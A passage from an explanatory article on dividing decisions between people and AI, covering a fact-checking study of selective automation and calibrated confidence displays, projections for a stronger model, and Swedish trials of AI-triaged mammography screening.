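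The largest prediction error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the AI's confident cases were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the key assumption. The effect was small because people and the AI mostly relied on different evidence. The correlation between their probabilities was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A doctor and an AI reading the same X-ray would probably share far more evidence, so predictions based on V(x) could be much less accurate.

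### Three levels or an exact number

Where the law requires a person to make every decision, the remaining choice is what to show that person. The three-level signal showed 24% for probabilities below 0.40, 57% for those from 0.40 to 0.68, and 81% for higher ones. People did as well with these three numbers as with the exact probabilities.

A designer could show the levels as red, yellow and green, but the experiment showed probabilities, so it didn't test how people respond to colours. The cut-offs also suit a task where both mistakes are equally bad. Anna, who wants a biopsy if her chance of cancer is above 10%, would see the same signal at 5% as at 35%. Patients like her would need a cut-off at 10%, and Ben would need a different one.

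Exaggerating the AI's confidence would probably help only until people noticed. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best exaggeration would show probabilities of 75% or more as 100% and probabilities of 32% or less as 0%. Accuracy would rise to 74.7% if people believed these numbers. Once people learned what the numbers really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the AI's actual probabilities.

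### What changes with a stronger model

Since V(x) describes people, it can also predict what would happen if they worked with a different AI. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, about 5,000 of the statements and calibrated its answers. They then combined its probabilities with the V(x) they had measured in 2024. Their figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from the earlier ones because they cover only these 5,000 statements:

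| Model | AI alone | People decide every case and see the probability | Best selective automation | Share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, having people decide every case was slightly more accurate than full automation. With Sol and web search, having people decide every case would be 3.4 points less accurate than full automation, because people would overrule many more correct predictions. Selective automation would still be the most accurate, but its lead over full automation would shrink from about 2.3 points to less than half a point. People would judge 139 of every 1,000 statements, which would add only three or four correct answers. Most of those 139 statements lie near the edges of the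 range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are barely better than the AI.

These are predictions, because nobody in this experiment has checked statements with Sol's help. They assume that people would judge the statements Sol is uncertain about as accurately as they judged GPT-4o's uncertain ones, which probably overestimates people. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so some of what they added was probably information from a search. Sol with web search can find that information too, and a statement it is still uncertain about is likely to be hard for a person with a search engine.

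Sol may also look worse than it is because the researchers couldn't easily get its token probabilities. They asked it to state a number instead, and models often round these numbers. Switching GPT-4o from token probabilities to stated numbers lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%.

The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label, and found that in 12 of them the label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. If the same proportion held for all its disagreements, Sol would be clearly wrong about only roughly 5% of the statements, instead of almost 14%. Twenty is a small sample, and the check would have missed statements where Sol agreed with a wrong label. But bad labels pull calibrated probabilities towards the middle, so with better labels even fewer statements might be worth handing over.

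On the other hand, Sol may have found the labelled statements online, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this explains much of its accuracy, because it disagreed with the labels so often.

The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 are specific to these participants and this task. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might beat the AI over a wider range. The statements were politically neutral, and people might resist the AI more on subjects they care about. A hospital or bank would have to measure V(x) with its own staff, or the average harm of their decisions if some mistakes are worse than others. It would also have to repeat the measurements when the AI improves, at least for the cases that are still difficult for the new model.

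### Sharing the work in breast screening

A large trial in Sweden has tested a more cautious way to divide the work. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI's score determined how many radiologists would read the scan.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but were instructed to read the scan themselves first. The radiologists made every decision about whether to call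 a woman back for more tests.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report what happened after the screening. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared:

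| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, without more false alarms. The 12% difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

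The higher sensitivity doesn't yet show how much women benefited. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding them earlier could still help many of these women. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive type of early cancer did not increase.

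Like the reallocation that Raghu and colleagues proposed, the design uses AI to direct human attention to the riskiest scans. But it is not selective automation, since at least one radiologist read each scan. The trial can't show how many cancers the AI would have missed if it had cleared the low-scoring scans alone. It also can't separate the effects of the scores and the marks, or show how well one radiologist would have done without either.

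The radiologists' decisions suggest that it would be risky to let the AI alone call women back at the other end of the scale. The AI flagged about 1.2% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. Calling back all 655 would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, on top of the 1,110 that radiologists called back across the whole group. Some of those 400 may have had cancers that the radiologists dismissed, but probably most did not.

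The score may also have changed how radiologists read the scans. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to know it so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Without the scores, a single reader might have done worse on the same low-risk scans. V(x) captures this kind of response, but simulations based on old readings miss it.

Results may differ elsewhere because all the scans came from one make of machine and went through one AI system, in a country where radiologists call back relatively few women. The developers had set the scores so that each level would contain about a tenth of scans, but only 7.2% of these women's scans received a 10. A hospital would need to check for this kind of shift among its own patients before using a score to decide which scans nobody would read.

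Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, offers some evidence on screening without a first human reader. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as screening with two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). However, the AI worked alone only for the first reading. Hernström and colleagues explain that two radiologists discussed any scan the AI scored above a threshold. The trial therefore automated only the low-risk decisions and left the rest to people. A direct test would randomly assign low-scoring scans to one radiologist or none, and it would need a very large number of women because so few of those scans contain cancer.
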